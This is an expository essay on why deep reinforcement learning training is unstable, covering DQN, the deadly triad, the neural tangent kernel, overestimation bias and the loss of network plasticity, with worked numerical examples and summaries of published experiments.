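# Deep reinforcement learning as a distinct subject: why its training behaves as neither deep learning nor reinforcement learning predicts

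## What deep learning and reinforcement learning each assume, and what changes when they are combined

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) combines two older fields by training a neural network with a loss built from rewards. Deep learning contributes the network, which consists of layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the weights of the connections between units until the network maps inputs such as images to useful outputs. Reinforcement learning contributes the problem of learning by trial and error how to act to collect the most reward. Researchers have used deep RL to train robot controllers, language models whose answers people prefer, and programs that play Atari games, Go and StarCraft.

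Deep learning and reinforcement learning each have a theory of when learning works, but neither theory covers the combination. In their review for neuroscientists, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote that combining the two had raised "computational issues which do not arise within either deep learning or RL alone". Judging that claim requires knowing what each field assumes, which a very small example can show.

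Take a robot in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, with an exit to the right of D. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right; a move left from A keeps it in A. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns nothing. The robot's only input is a camera image of its current cell.

### Supervised training

In the supervised version of this problem, a person takes a few thousand pictures in the corridor and writes the correct answer on each, say the number of steps to the exit. A network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives picture $x$ and outputs a guess. Training lowers the average squared error between guesses and labels by gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For one picture with label $y$ the step is

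$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - f_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The pictures and the labels are the same on the last day of training as on the first.

The guarantee here concerns generalisation, meaning accuracy on pictures the network has not seen. Suppose the $n$ pictures are independent samples from one distribution and the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a predictor fixed in advance, the chance that its average loss on the sample differs from its true expected loss by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 pictures and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that is less than one in a thousand. Training picks a predictor after seeing the data, so the theorems that cover it need a correction for how many predictors it could have picked. The simple corrections are far too loose to explain how well large networks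 generalise. These theorems still assume that the samples are independent and that the distribution is the same in training and in use. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) note in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks typically work well under these conditions and struggle on inputs very different from their training data.

### Reinforcement learning

Now take the labels away. The robot is in a state $s$ (its cell), chooses an action $a$ (left or right), and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return from step $t$ is the sum of later rewards, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

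$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. In the corridor, the best policy is always to go right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of D, C, B and A under that policy are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

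Each of these numbers is 0.9 times its neighbour's, and most value learning exploits that relation. The robot need not wait until the end of the episode to learn about C. It can move to D, look up its current estimate for D, and compare. The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

the reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value, minus the current estimate. If the robot currently has 0 for C and 0.5 for D, a move from C to D gives $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for C rises to 0.045. Training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is bootstrapping. The 0.5 was itself wrong (the right figure is 1), so the robot has just learned from an error, although in a useful direction.

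Q-learning applies the same idea to the best policy. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and the maximum stands for the best action in the next state, whatever the robot in fact does there. Q-learning is therefore off-policy: it can learn about one policy from data that a different or older policy produced. An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy produced.

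Policy-gradient methods skip the value estimate and adjust the policy itself. The simplest, REINFORCE, makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the start (most implementations drop the factor $\gamma^t$). There is no bootstrapping in this formula, since $G_t$ is the return that the robot actually collected. But the expectation is over the policy's own behaviour, so after every update the old data are, strictly, out of date. Many algorithms train both kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value.

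Using rewards does not, by itself, make a problem as different from supervised learning as one might expect. Jaeger and Geiger used one-step Q-learning to train a standard image classifier on ten classes of small photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. It reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% with the usual supervised loss. They also showed that applying the policy gradient to labelled data, with accuracy as the reward, leads back to the supervised loss. The experiment used only one dataset, the reward for every class was known, and they warn that Q-learning may do worse with many classes. But a loss built from rewards trained a deep network without trouble when the data stayed fixed and each episode lasted one step. The difficulties arise when episodes last longer and when the robot collects its own data.

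### DQN, the first system to join them reliably

People had tried the combination long before. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon learned strong play with a small network and TD learning, but attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Botvinick and colleagues describe the obstacle as instability. They write that reinforcement learning with tables and linear features "reliably moved toward better and better behaviors", but that models using neural networks often collapsed or stopped improving.

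The change came with the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested on seven Atari games. With one architecture and one set of hyperparameters it beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The network receives the last four screen images and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training repeats the following loop:

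1. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent takes a random action; otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. It stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million frames.
3. It draws 32 stored transitions at random.
4. For each it computes the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, or just $y = r$ if the episode ended there.
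5. It takes one gradient step on $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, treating $y$ as if it were a fixed label.
6. Every so often it copies the weights $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

The separate weights $\theta^-$ in steps 4 and 6 belong to the target network. The 2015 version of DQN uses them to compute its targets, whereas the 2013 version uses the current weights.

Both additions make the problem look more like supervised learning. A robot walking through the corridor produces long runs of nearly identical pictures, and drawing at random from the buffer breaks them up. Random draws also combine data from many past policies, so the mix of pictures changes slowly even when the policy changes fast. The target network keeps the labels fixed between one copy of the weights and the next.

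Game scores for the agent with and without these parts indicate how much each contributed. David Silver, a DQN co-author, gave the scores, and lecture slides from Duke University (2025) reproduce them.

| Version of the agent | Breakout | Enduro | River Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both parts | 317 | 1006 | 7447 |
| Replay only | 241 | 831 | 4103 |
| Target network only | 10 | 142 | 2868 |
| With neither | 3 | 29 | 1453 |

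With neither replay nor the target network, the agent barely plays Breakout. Replay accounts for most of the improvement, but it is harder to say why. Mnih and colleagues list several advantages: replay removes correlation between samples, slows the drift of the data and lets the agent use each transition many times. Comparing scores with and without the buffer does not show how much each advantage contributes, so people can cite the same table for quite different explanations of the instability. *Deep Q-learning* (2022) says that replay and the target network improve convergence but do not guarantee it.

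### What the theory of reinforcement learning guarantees

The strongest result is for tables, where the robot keeps a separate number for each state and action. Q-learning then converges to the optimal values $Q^*$ provided that the robot keeps visiting every state-action pair and the learning rates shrink toward zero at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). It does not matter which policy collects the data. The reason lies in the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^*$, which replaces every entry of the table by its expected Q-learning target. For any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$,

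$$\max_{s,a}|\mathcal{T}^*Q_1 - \mathcal{T}^*Q_2| \le \gamma \max_{s,a}|Q_1 - Q_2|.$$

A map that shrinks all distances in this way is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting values. If every entry in the corridor starts at zero, the first sweep makes "right from D" correct, the second makes "right from C" correct, and all eight entries are exact after five sweeps. Some targets are computed from wrong estimates, but the resulting errors disappear as the sweeps continue.

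A table doesn't generalise, since updating the value of C leaves the value of D unchanged, and it is impractical for a game with more screens than anyone could list. Linear features are a modest step up. Each cell is described by a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$, such as its brightness and the apparent size of the exit, and its value is $V(s) = \phi(s)\cdot\theta$. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that TD learning with linear features converges with probability one if the updates follow a single endless trajectory of a Markov chain and the learning rates again shrink suitably. Every state in the chain must be able to reach every other, and visits to a state must not be locked to a fixed cycle. The corridor becomes such a chain if the robot restarts in A after each exit and sometimes moves each way. The theorem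 covers evaluating a fixed policy, not improving it.

The proof needs a projection as well as the Bellman update. After the update, the values may no longer be a weighted sum of the features, so the projection replaces them with the nearest values that are. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) gives the key step, which is that the update and projection together form a contraction with factor $\gamma$ when the distance measure weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The Bellman update for a fixed policy is a contraction in this measure, and the projection never increases the distance between two sets of values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that both parts of the argument must use the same weighting, which on-policy sampling supplies.

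The theorem guarantees that the estimates converge, but its guarantee of their accuracy is weaker. If the features can express the true value function, the estimates converge to it. Otherwise, a triangle inequality bounds the final error by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features allow. That factor is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, though using the orthogonality of the projection reduces it to about 7.

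Without on-policy sampling, the two halves of the proof no longer combine to guarantee convergence. *TD Convergence* (2023) notes that even linear TD can diverge when the states come from another distribution, and that little is known about guarantees for other kinds of approximator. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) uses a factor $c \ge 1$ to measure how far the off-policy distribution departs from the on-policy one. For chains in which every possible transition can also run backwards, it proves convergence whenever $\gamma < 2/(c+1)$. This allows $c$ up to about 1.22 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 1.02 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so linear TD may well converge under much larger departures, but a buffer of a million frames from many past policies is far outside what the theorem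 covers.

### Which conditions fail in the combination

Suppose now that a DQN learns the corridor from camera pictures. The first condition to fail is the fixed distribution, because the data depend on the policy. If the early estimates happen to favour moving left, the buffer fills with pictures of A, and the network learns a lot about A and almost nothing about D. If the estimates later favour moving right, the new pictures come mostly from the other end. Mnih and colleagues gave nearly the same example and warned that such feedback loops could trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge.

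Collecting the data in advance does not avoid this problem. Jaeger and Geiger describe a network trained on recordings of expert drivers, who always keep to the middle of the lane. When the network drifts slightly, it receives views that are absent from the recordings, performs worse on them, and drifts further. The usual remedy is to train the network on data from its own driving, including its mistakes, which makes the data depend on the policy again.

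The second condition is that labels stay fixed. In the supervised corridor, the label on a picture of C never changes. In Q-learning, it is 0.9 times the network's current output for the best action in D, so the label for the same picture, action and reward changes during training. The gradient step doesn't account for this because it differentiates the prediction and holds the target constant. Lecturers at Tulane University call TD learning with an approximator a semi-gradient method for that reason. The usual argument for gradient descent, that small enough steps reduce a fixed loss, doesn't apply because the loss changes as the labels do.

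Tabular Q-learning also has moving targets and data that the policy selects, but it converges as long as it keeps visiting every state-action pair. That guarantee is lost with a neural network because all states share one set of weights.

### The gradient kernel

The effect of shared weights has an exact form, and every explanation of deep RL's behaviour makes use of it. Suppose training takes one step on input $x'$, where the error is $e$, so that the weights change by $\alpha\, e\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$. To first order in the learning rate, the output at any other input $x$ changes by

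$$\Delta f(x) \approx \alpha\, e\; \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The inner product $k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$ is the gradient kernel, known in the literature as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes it as a measure of how similar the two inputs are under the current weights.

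For a table, $k$ is 1 when $x$ and $x'$ are the same entry and 0 otherwise. For linear features, it is $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which can be large for different states but never changes during training. For a neural network, it can also be large for different states, and it changes with every update.

In the step from C to D, the estimates were 0 and 0.5, the TD error was 0.45 and the learning rate was 0.1. In a table, the estimate for C rises to 0.045, D's does not change, and the error falls to 0.405. In a network, the pictures of C and D look alike, so we can take $k(C,C) = 1$ and $k(D,C) = 0.8$. The estimate for C again rises by 0.045, but D's also rises by 0.036, although the robot has learned nothing about D. This raises the target for C by about 70% as much as the estimate for C rose, so the error falls only to 0.437. If $0.9 \times k(D,C)$ were larger than $k(C,C)$, the error would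 grow at every such step, unless visits to D itself pulled its estimate back down. On-policy data contain those visits in the right proportion, but off-policy data may not. A frozen target network keeps the target fixed until the next copy, when the target takes in the rise in D's estimate.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the same calculation for all state-action pairs at once. With $Q$ as a vector, one expected update gives, up to terms of order $\alpha^2$,

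$$Q' = Q + \alpha\, K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q - Q),$$

where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of how often each pair appears in the replay buffer. The formula gives each departure from supervised learning its own term: the shared weights are in $K$, the data in $D$ and the moving targets in $\mathcal{T}^*Q$. Because the terms multiply, the effect of one depends on the state of the others, and this is a good part of why people can look at the same failure and blame different causes.

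Achiam and colleagues also derived a condition on a constant $K$ under which the update is still a contraction toward $Q^*$. Given small enough steps, the total influence of all other state-action pairs on each pair, weighted by the data, must stay below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ of that pair's influence on itself. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is about 0.5 per cent, so a network that generalises at all violates the condition. They call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that it can explain why linear TD works as often as it does, so violating it does not prove that training will fail. As of 2019 they knew of no convergence guarantee for deep Q-learning in its standard form.

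The kernel formula holds for any differentiable network and a small enough step, but kernel theory adds assumptions under which $K$ hardly changes during training. Those assumptions are much harder to defend in deep reinforcement learning. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) observes that the usual ones are inconsistent with the common way of training in reinforcement learning.

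### A test for phenomena of the combination

It is now possible to make the claim of Botvinick and colleagues precise enough to check. A phenomenon belongs to the combination if it meets three conditions:

1. It is absent or weak when the same algorithm learns the same task with a table or linear features.
2. It is absent or weak when the same network trains on fixed labels.
3. It is present when the network and the algorithm are joined.

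Many familiar problems come from only one of the two fields. Jaeger and Geiger describe a beginner who plays chess only against a grandmaster-level program, loses every game, and so receives the same reward whatever it does. A tabular learner would have the same difficulty, so this is a reinforcement learning problem. A network that memorises a small set of labelled pictures and does badly on new ones has a deep learning problem. The collapses and plateaus that held up the field before DQN are better candidates for problems caused by the combination, but Botvinick and colleagues report them as history, without a controlled comparison.

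Diverging value estimates meet the first condition only in part. They do not occur in tabular Q-learning under its usual assumptions, but linear TD can diverge on off-policy data. The useful comparison is therefore on a task and data distribution where training converges with linear features but not with a network.

The test is also stricter than the original claim. The phenomena that Botvinick and colleagues count as new include a beneficial one. Recurrent networks (networks with an internal memory) trained by RL on a series of related tasks become able to adapt to a further task without any change in their weights. But language models trained only to predict fixed text also pick up new tasks from examples in their input, so it is doubtful that this effect meets the second condition.

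Passing the test does not identify a cause either. Switching from a DQN to fixed labels usually freezes both the targets and the data, so the two then have to be varied separately. There are three main explanations for the trouble. The first is that the network learns value estimates from other estimates, and shared weights can feed errors back into their own targets, especially with off-policy data (the "deadly triad"). The second is that the network trains on changing targets, which leaves it less able to fit new ones than a fresh network would be (plasticity loss). The third is that the agent generates its own training data, so a policy that avoids an action because its estimated value is too low doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate.

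## The view that instability comes from learning value estimates from other estimates

The first of the three explanations is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers built small examples, with a few states and linear features, in which value estimates grow without bound even though every correct value is zero. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook later named the three things these examples share the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. On this account, deep networks have the same problem, and bootstrapping is what lets an error reinforce itself. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes divergence to methods that build targets from their own estimates, whether the approximator is linear or nonlinear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes bootstrapping with a changing neural approximator as DQN's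 central difficulty.

### Two states and one weight

The smallest example has two states and a single weight $w$. The estimated value of the first state is $w$ and that of the second is $2w$. The first state leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose training updates only the first state. Its TD error is $2\gamma w - w$ and the gradient of its value is 1, which gives

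$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each step multiplies the weight by 1.098. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2.5 after ten steps and about 11,500 after a hundred. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it, and the weight grows for any discount above one half. In terms of the gradient kernel, a step on the first state changes the second state's value by twice as much as the first's, so the target rises 1.98 times as fast as the estimate.

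Removing any one ingredient of the triad stops the growth. With a table, the second value would stay at 2 and the first would settle at 1.98, which is wrong but finite. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of zero, and $w$ would shrink by a tenth at each step. On-policy data would also stop the growth. Suppose the second state leads back to itself. An update there lowers $w$ by $0.04\alpha w$, and an update on the first state raises it by $0.98\alpha w$, so undoing one update on the first state takes about 25 on the second. A robot that follows the transitions makes enough of these updates because it spends nearly all its time in the second state. Sampling the two states equally often does not produce enough of them, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows that the values diverge in that case too.

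Making the problem more like supervised learning, by fitting the current target exactly before computing a new one, doesn't help here. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that each round then multiplies $w$ by $2\gamma$, nearly doubling it. A target network only delays this growth, by the time between copies.

### An update without a loss

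The TD update is not the gradient of any fixed loss, so the usual guarantee for gradient descent doesn't cover it. The last two cells of the corridor are enough to check this. For a robot that always moves right and keeps its values in a table, the updates are

$$\Delta V(C) = \alpha\big(\gamma V(D) - V(C)\big), \qquad \Delta V(D) = \alpha\big(1 - V(D)\big).$$

If both updates were slopes of one function, the effect of $V(D)$ on the first would equal the effect of $V(C)$ on the second, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. But the first effect is $\alpha\gamma$ and the second is zero, since the estimate for C is updated using the estimate for D and not the reverse. The two updates therefore can't be slopes of a single loss.

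*Reinforcement Learning* treats the missing objective as the root cause of divergence, but this is too strong, since the table in this example converges without a loss. Fu and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent can be written as a series of changing objectives, so a changing objective is not in itself a problem. The lack of a loss removes a guarantee of convergence, but whether the values diverge depends on the features and the data.

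Better features do not always prevent divergence either. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a counterexample in which Q-learning with linear features diverges. The usual textbook version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so the correct values are all zero. Its features can represent these values, or any others, exactly. But the weights grow without limit when training updates all states equally often while evaluating a policy that always moves to the seventh state. Unlike in the two-state example, fitting each target exactly would prevent the divergence, because an approximator that can represent every target would then behave like a table.

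*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that two of the three ingredients may be enough for divergence. The 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which proved that on-policy TD converges with linear features, also gives an example of a nonlinear approximator with which on-policy TD diverges.

### The upward bias of the maximum

Q-learning has a second source of inflated values, which needs neither shared weights nor off-policy data. Its target contains the largest of several estimates, and the largest estimate tends to be one that noise has pushed up. Even if each estimate $\hat Q$ is right on average,

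$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big].$$

The largest of several noisy value estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is correct on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the larger estimate is $-1$ only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.5. With the 18 actions of the full Atari controller, the largest estimate averages almost exactly 1. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on function approximation in reinforcement learning.

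Bootstrapping then passes the bias from state to state. If fresh noise adds a bias $b$ to the maximum in every state, the overestimate $E$ settles where $E = \gamma(E + b)$, or $E = \gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. For $b = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 49.5, which is large but finite, unlike the weight in the two-state example, which grows without bound. A table with shrinking learning rates eventually averages the noise away, but a network trained at a constant rate keeps producing more.

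Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set does not tend to overestimate the value of the chosen action.

### What happens in deep networks

The obvious objection to this view is that DQN has all three ingredients and still learned to play many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore varied each ingredient to find out when the triad is harmful. They combined four ways of computing the target with three lengths of return (1, 3 or 10 real rewards before bootstrapping), four network sizes and seven ways of drawing from the buffer. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times on each of 57 games, for about 20 million frames a run.

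Rewards lay between $-1$ and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. They used the term soft divergence for estimates that passed this limit, and the table gives the share of runs in which this happened. Prioritised replay, in the third row, draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce.

| Comparison | Plain Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
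|---|---|---|
| All settings together | 61% | about 10% |
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% | also falls |
| From weaker to stronger prioritisation | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |

Most of these results fit the theory well. Values inflated less often with less bootstrapping and more often when the data was further from the policy's own. Comparing targets separates two sources of inflation, the bias of the maximum and the moving target. Double Q-learning for DQN reduces both by choosing the action with the current network and evaluating it with the target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a reversed version, which evaluates with the current network and so reduces only the bias. Its rate of inflated values was 33%, about halfway between plain and double Q-learning, which suggests that both sources matter.

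Longer returns have a larger effect than the discount alone would explain. Over ten steps the discount is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and the weight in the two-state example would still grow with a discount of that size. Another likely reason is that screens ten steps apart look less alike than neighbouring ones, so updating the first changes the value of the second less. The experiments did not measure this.

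No run diverged far enough to overflow the computer's number format, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. The agents used the optimiser Adam, which moves each weight by roughly its step size, here 0.0001, however large the error is. Over the roughly 1.2 million updates in a run, a weight could therefore move by about 120 in total, and a four-layer network cannot sustain exponential growth when each update is limited in this way.

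The better evidence against runaway growth is that the estimates often passed a million and then fell below 100 again. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding one more trainable number $u$, so that the values become $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. With equal updates on both states, the estimates first explode and then settle at zero. As they grow, training also increases $u$, which lowers the ratio between the two values from 2 toward 1, and the target eventually stops exceeding the estimate. A deep network can adjust its features in many more ways, so it is plausible that the Atari agents recovered like this, though nobody traced their recovery to the features.

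### Network size and the choice of data

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. This was the only one of their predictions that clearly failed. With plain Q-learning, larger networks produced inflated values more often, although they also scored higher.

Fu and colleagues found the opposite on stability. They used eight problems, including mazes, a pendulum and a random graph, that were small enough for them to compute every correct value. Their cleanest procedure computes the exact target for every state and action, fits a network to all of them, and repeats. They compared the result with the best approximation of the true values that the same network could represent. For small networks the gap was large, so learning from bootstrapped targets had made them less accurate than they could have been. For large networks the gap mostly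 disappeared. This may be because the network has to represent every intermediate set of values as well as the solution.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. When a large network fits every target almost exactly, its update becomes nearly tabular, as in Baird's example with exact fitting. DQN takes a single gradient step on 32 transitions before the data change, and more capacity does not guarantee a nearly tabular update under those conditions. Fu and colleagues also report divergence in 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation, but they used a different threshold, so this figure can't be compared with the 61%.

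Their results on data are harder to reconcile with the triad. With exact targets, weightings that spread over many states and actions gave higher returns than on-policy weighting, even when they changed a lot during training. If off-policy data were the main danger, on-policy weighting should have done best. It did do better than uniform weighting when the agents learned from a replay buffer, with sampling error. With networks of 16 units per layer, on-policy weighting reached a normalised return of 0.45 and uniform weighting reached 0.19. With 64 units, the figures were 0.39 and 0.25. Broad coverage matters, but these experiments don't show that the policy's own distribution is unimportant.

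Fu and colleagues also isolated the effect of moving targets by replacing each new target with a weighted average of the new and old values. Slowing the target down helped slightly with the two smallest networks. In most other cases, the fastest-moving target led to the fastest learning and the highest final performance. This is evidence against the speed of the target as a cause of instability, but not against bootstrapping, which was present throughout.

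### Using the kernel to prevent divergence

Achiam and colleagues looked for the cause of instability in how the network generalises. Training can violate their stability condition, which limits how much other state-action pairs influence each pair, without diverging. The two-state example violates the condition at every discount, because training updates only the first state and those updates also change the second state's value. Yet $w$ grows only when the discount is above one half.

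The condition does suggest how divergence starts in a deep network. Suppose some actions are rare in the buffer. Their values change mainly because the network generalises from other actions, and a network that generalises strongly may raise them all slightly. Bootstrapping copies the increase into the targets for earlier states. Training then raises the estimates for those states, generalisation raises the values of the rare actions again, and no data arrive to correct them.

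If this is right, cancelling the unwanted generalisation should make training stable. Achiam and colleagues built PreQN, an algorithm that does this within each batch. It computes the kernel matrix $K$ for the sampled transitions and solves $KZ = \delta$, where $\delta$ holds their TD errors. Using $Z$ in place of $\delta$ accounts for how the transitions in the batch affect each other's estimates, so each estimate moves by about the intended amount. The algorithm then shrinks the step until the actual changes point in nearly the same direction as the TD errors.

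PreQN trained stably without a target network on five simulated robot tasks, beating two standard algorithms on some and losing to them on others. This is decent evidence that generalisation between states contributes to divergence, although the step-size check may explain part of the stability. The success also depended on an unusual sine activation in the network's units. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, PreQN still diverged occasionally. A lower learning rate stopped this but also reduced performance.

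Less generalisation did not always produce a better agent. When Achiam and colleagues used sine units in TD3, one of the two standard algorithms, its updates moved the estimates more directly toward their targets, as expected from the kernel measurements. But it generally performed worse than with ReLU. They had not retuned TD3's other settings, so the comparison may be unfair to sine units. Still, an agent needs generalisation to learn at all, and it generalises less when its network's kernel is close to a table's.

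### Whether inflated values harm the policy

Defenders of the triad explanation can accept that value estimates rarely grow without bound and still argue that inflated estimates do harm long before that point. In the Atari experiments, settings that kept values within the possible range reached high scores more often, while agents trained with one-step returns produced many unrealistic estimates and played poorly.

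However, the harm comes from uneven inflation rather than from the size of the estimates. A greedy policy only compares actions, so adding 1,000 to every value would leave it unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues found some agents with estimates around 1,000 that played reasonably well, presumably for this reason. Uneven inflation can change the policy because the differences between actions are small. At the last cell of the corridor, with a discount of 0.99, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth about 0.98. If both estimates have risen to about 1,000, an error of 0.002% in favour of left is enough to reverse the choice.

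The correlation with scores also has another possible explanation. A ten-step return reduces bootstrapping, but it also propagates a reward ten times as far back in one update as a one-step return, which could improve play even if values were never inflated. The best single setting used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and the plain Q-learning target, which is the target most prone to inflation. A more convincing test would limit the values without changing the length of the return or anything else. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) proposes to counteract soft divergence by weakening each part of the triad, but that also changes several things that affect learning speed.

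### Controlled bootstrapping in 2026

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 preprint describes a more specific feedback loop. Many Q-networks share most of their layers between actions, with a separate output for each. When an action earns a reward, training raises its estimated value in the current state and, through the shared layers, in the similar next state. The maximum in the target is then more likely to select that action again, which raises the first estimate further. Chen and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing trap, and they prevent it by excluding the same action from the target's maximum after a rewarded step.

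Their evidence that the trap exists comes from a single game, *Alien*. They counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value was the one the agent had just taken, and the count was consistently high. But the best move often stays the same from one moment to the next, so accurate values would produce a high count too. When they removed the remedy in four games, performance clearly fell only in *Alien*. In the other three, the agent did about as well without it, and sometimes slightly better.

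The trap's effect is also limited, since by their own calculation it can raise a value to at most $r/(1-\gamma)$. Their training used only the sign of each reward, so with a discount of 0.99 the limit is 100, the largest value that van Hasselt and colleagues counted as possible. The trap could distort the choice between actions within that range, but it can't by itself explain estimates of a million.

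On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each, the complete algorithm had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 1.070, on a scale where a human player scores 1. BBF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, had 1.045, but it was well ahead on the ordinary mean, with 2.247 against 1.799. The algorithm combines sixteen networks, a limit on target values and resets of layers with lopsided weights. No experiment removes the limit alone, so the overall scores are weak evidence about bootstrapping.

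Chen and colleagues identify two sources of instability besides bootstrapping. One is noise in the choice of action. The other is a few weights growing far larger than the rest of their layer. They observed this more often with more updates per step of experience, and they connect it with a network's declining ability to learn.

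## The view that the cause is training a network on changing targets

Chen and colleagues' observation about a few oversized weights fits a second explanation, in which deep RL's failures are failures of neural network optimisation. When the targets change, gradient descent has to start from the weights learned on the old targets, which can be a much worse starting point than a random initialisation. On this view, any long sequence of changing tasks would cause these failures, with or without rewards. A DQN faces such a sequence because its targets change when it finds a new source of reward, when its policy improves, and whenever it copies its weights into the target network.

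Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that these changing prediction problems may be a major cause of deep RL's brittleness. The main argument comes from supervised experiments, in which networks become worse at learning even without an agent, reward or bootstrapping. If agents show the same decline, and if repairing the network helps them without changing the Q-learning update, then bootstrapping is just one of many ways to produce moving targets.

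### Measuring a network's ability to learn

An agent's own training loss is a poor guide to whether its network can still learn. A high TD error may only mean that the targets have become harder, and in a game with almost no rewards, a network that can only output zero has a very low TD error. Researchers therefore copy the network partway through training, train the copy on new targets for a fixed number of steps, and compare its final error with that of a freshly initialised network. Plasticity loss is the amount by which the copy's error exceeds the fresh network's.

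Lyle and colleagues write the test as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big], \qquad \theta' = \mathcal{O}(\theta_0, P_X, f),$$

where $f$ is a randomly drawn target function, $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the optimiser, which starts from the weights $\theta_0$ and stops when its budget runs out. They call $C$ target-fitting capacity, although it is an error, so a higher value is worse. If a fresh network reaches an error of 0.02 within the budget and a copy from late in training reaches 0.08, the late network has lost plasticity for these targets. With a budget a hundred times larger, both might reach 0.01, so a result means little without its budget.

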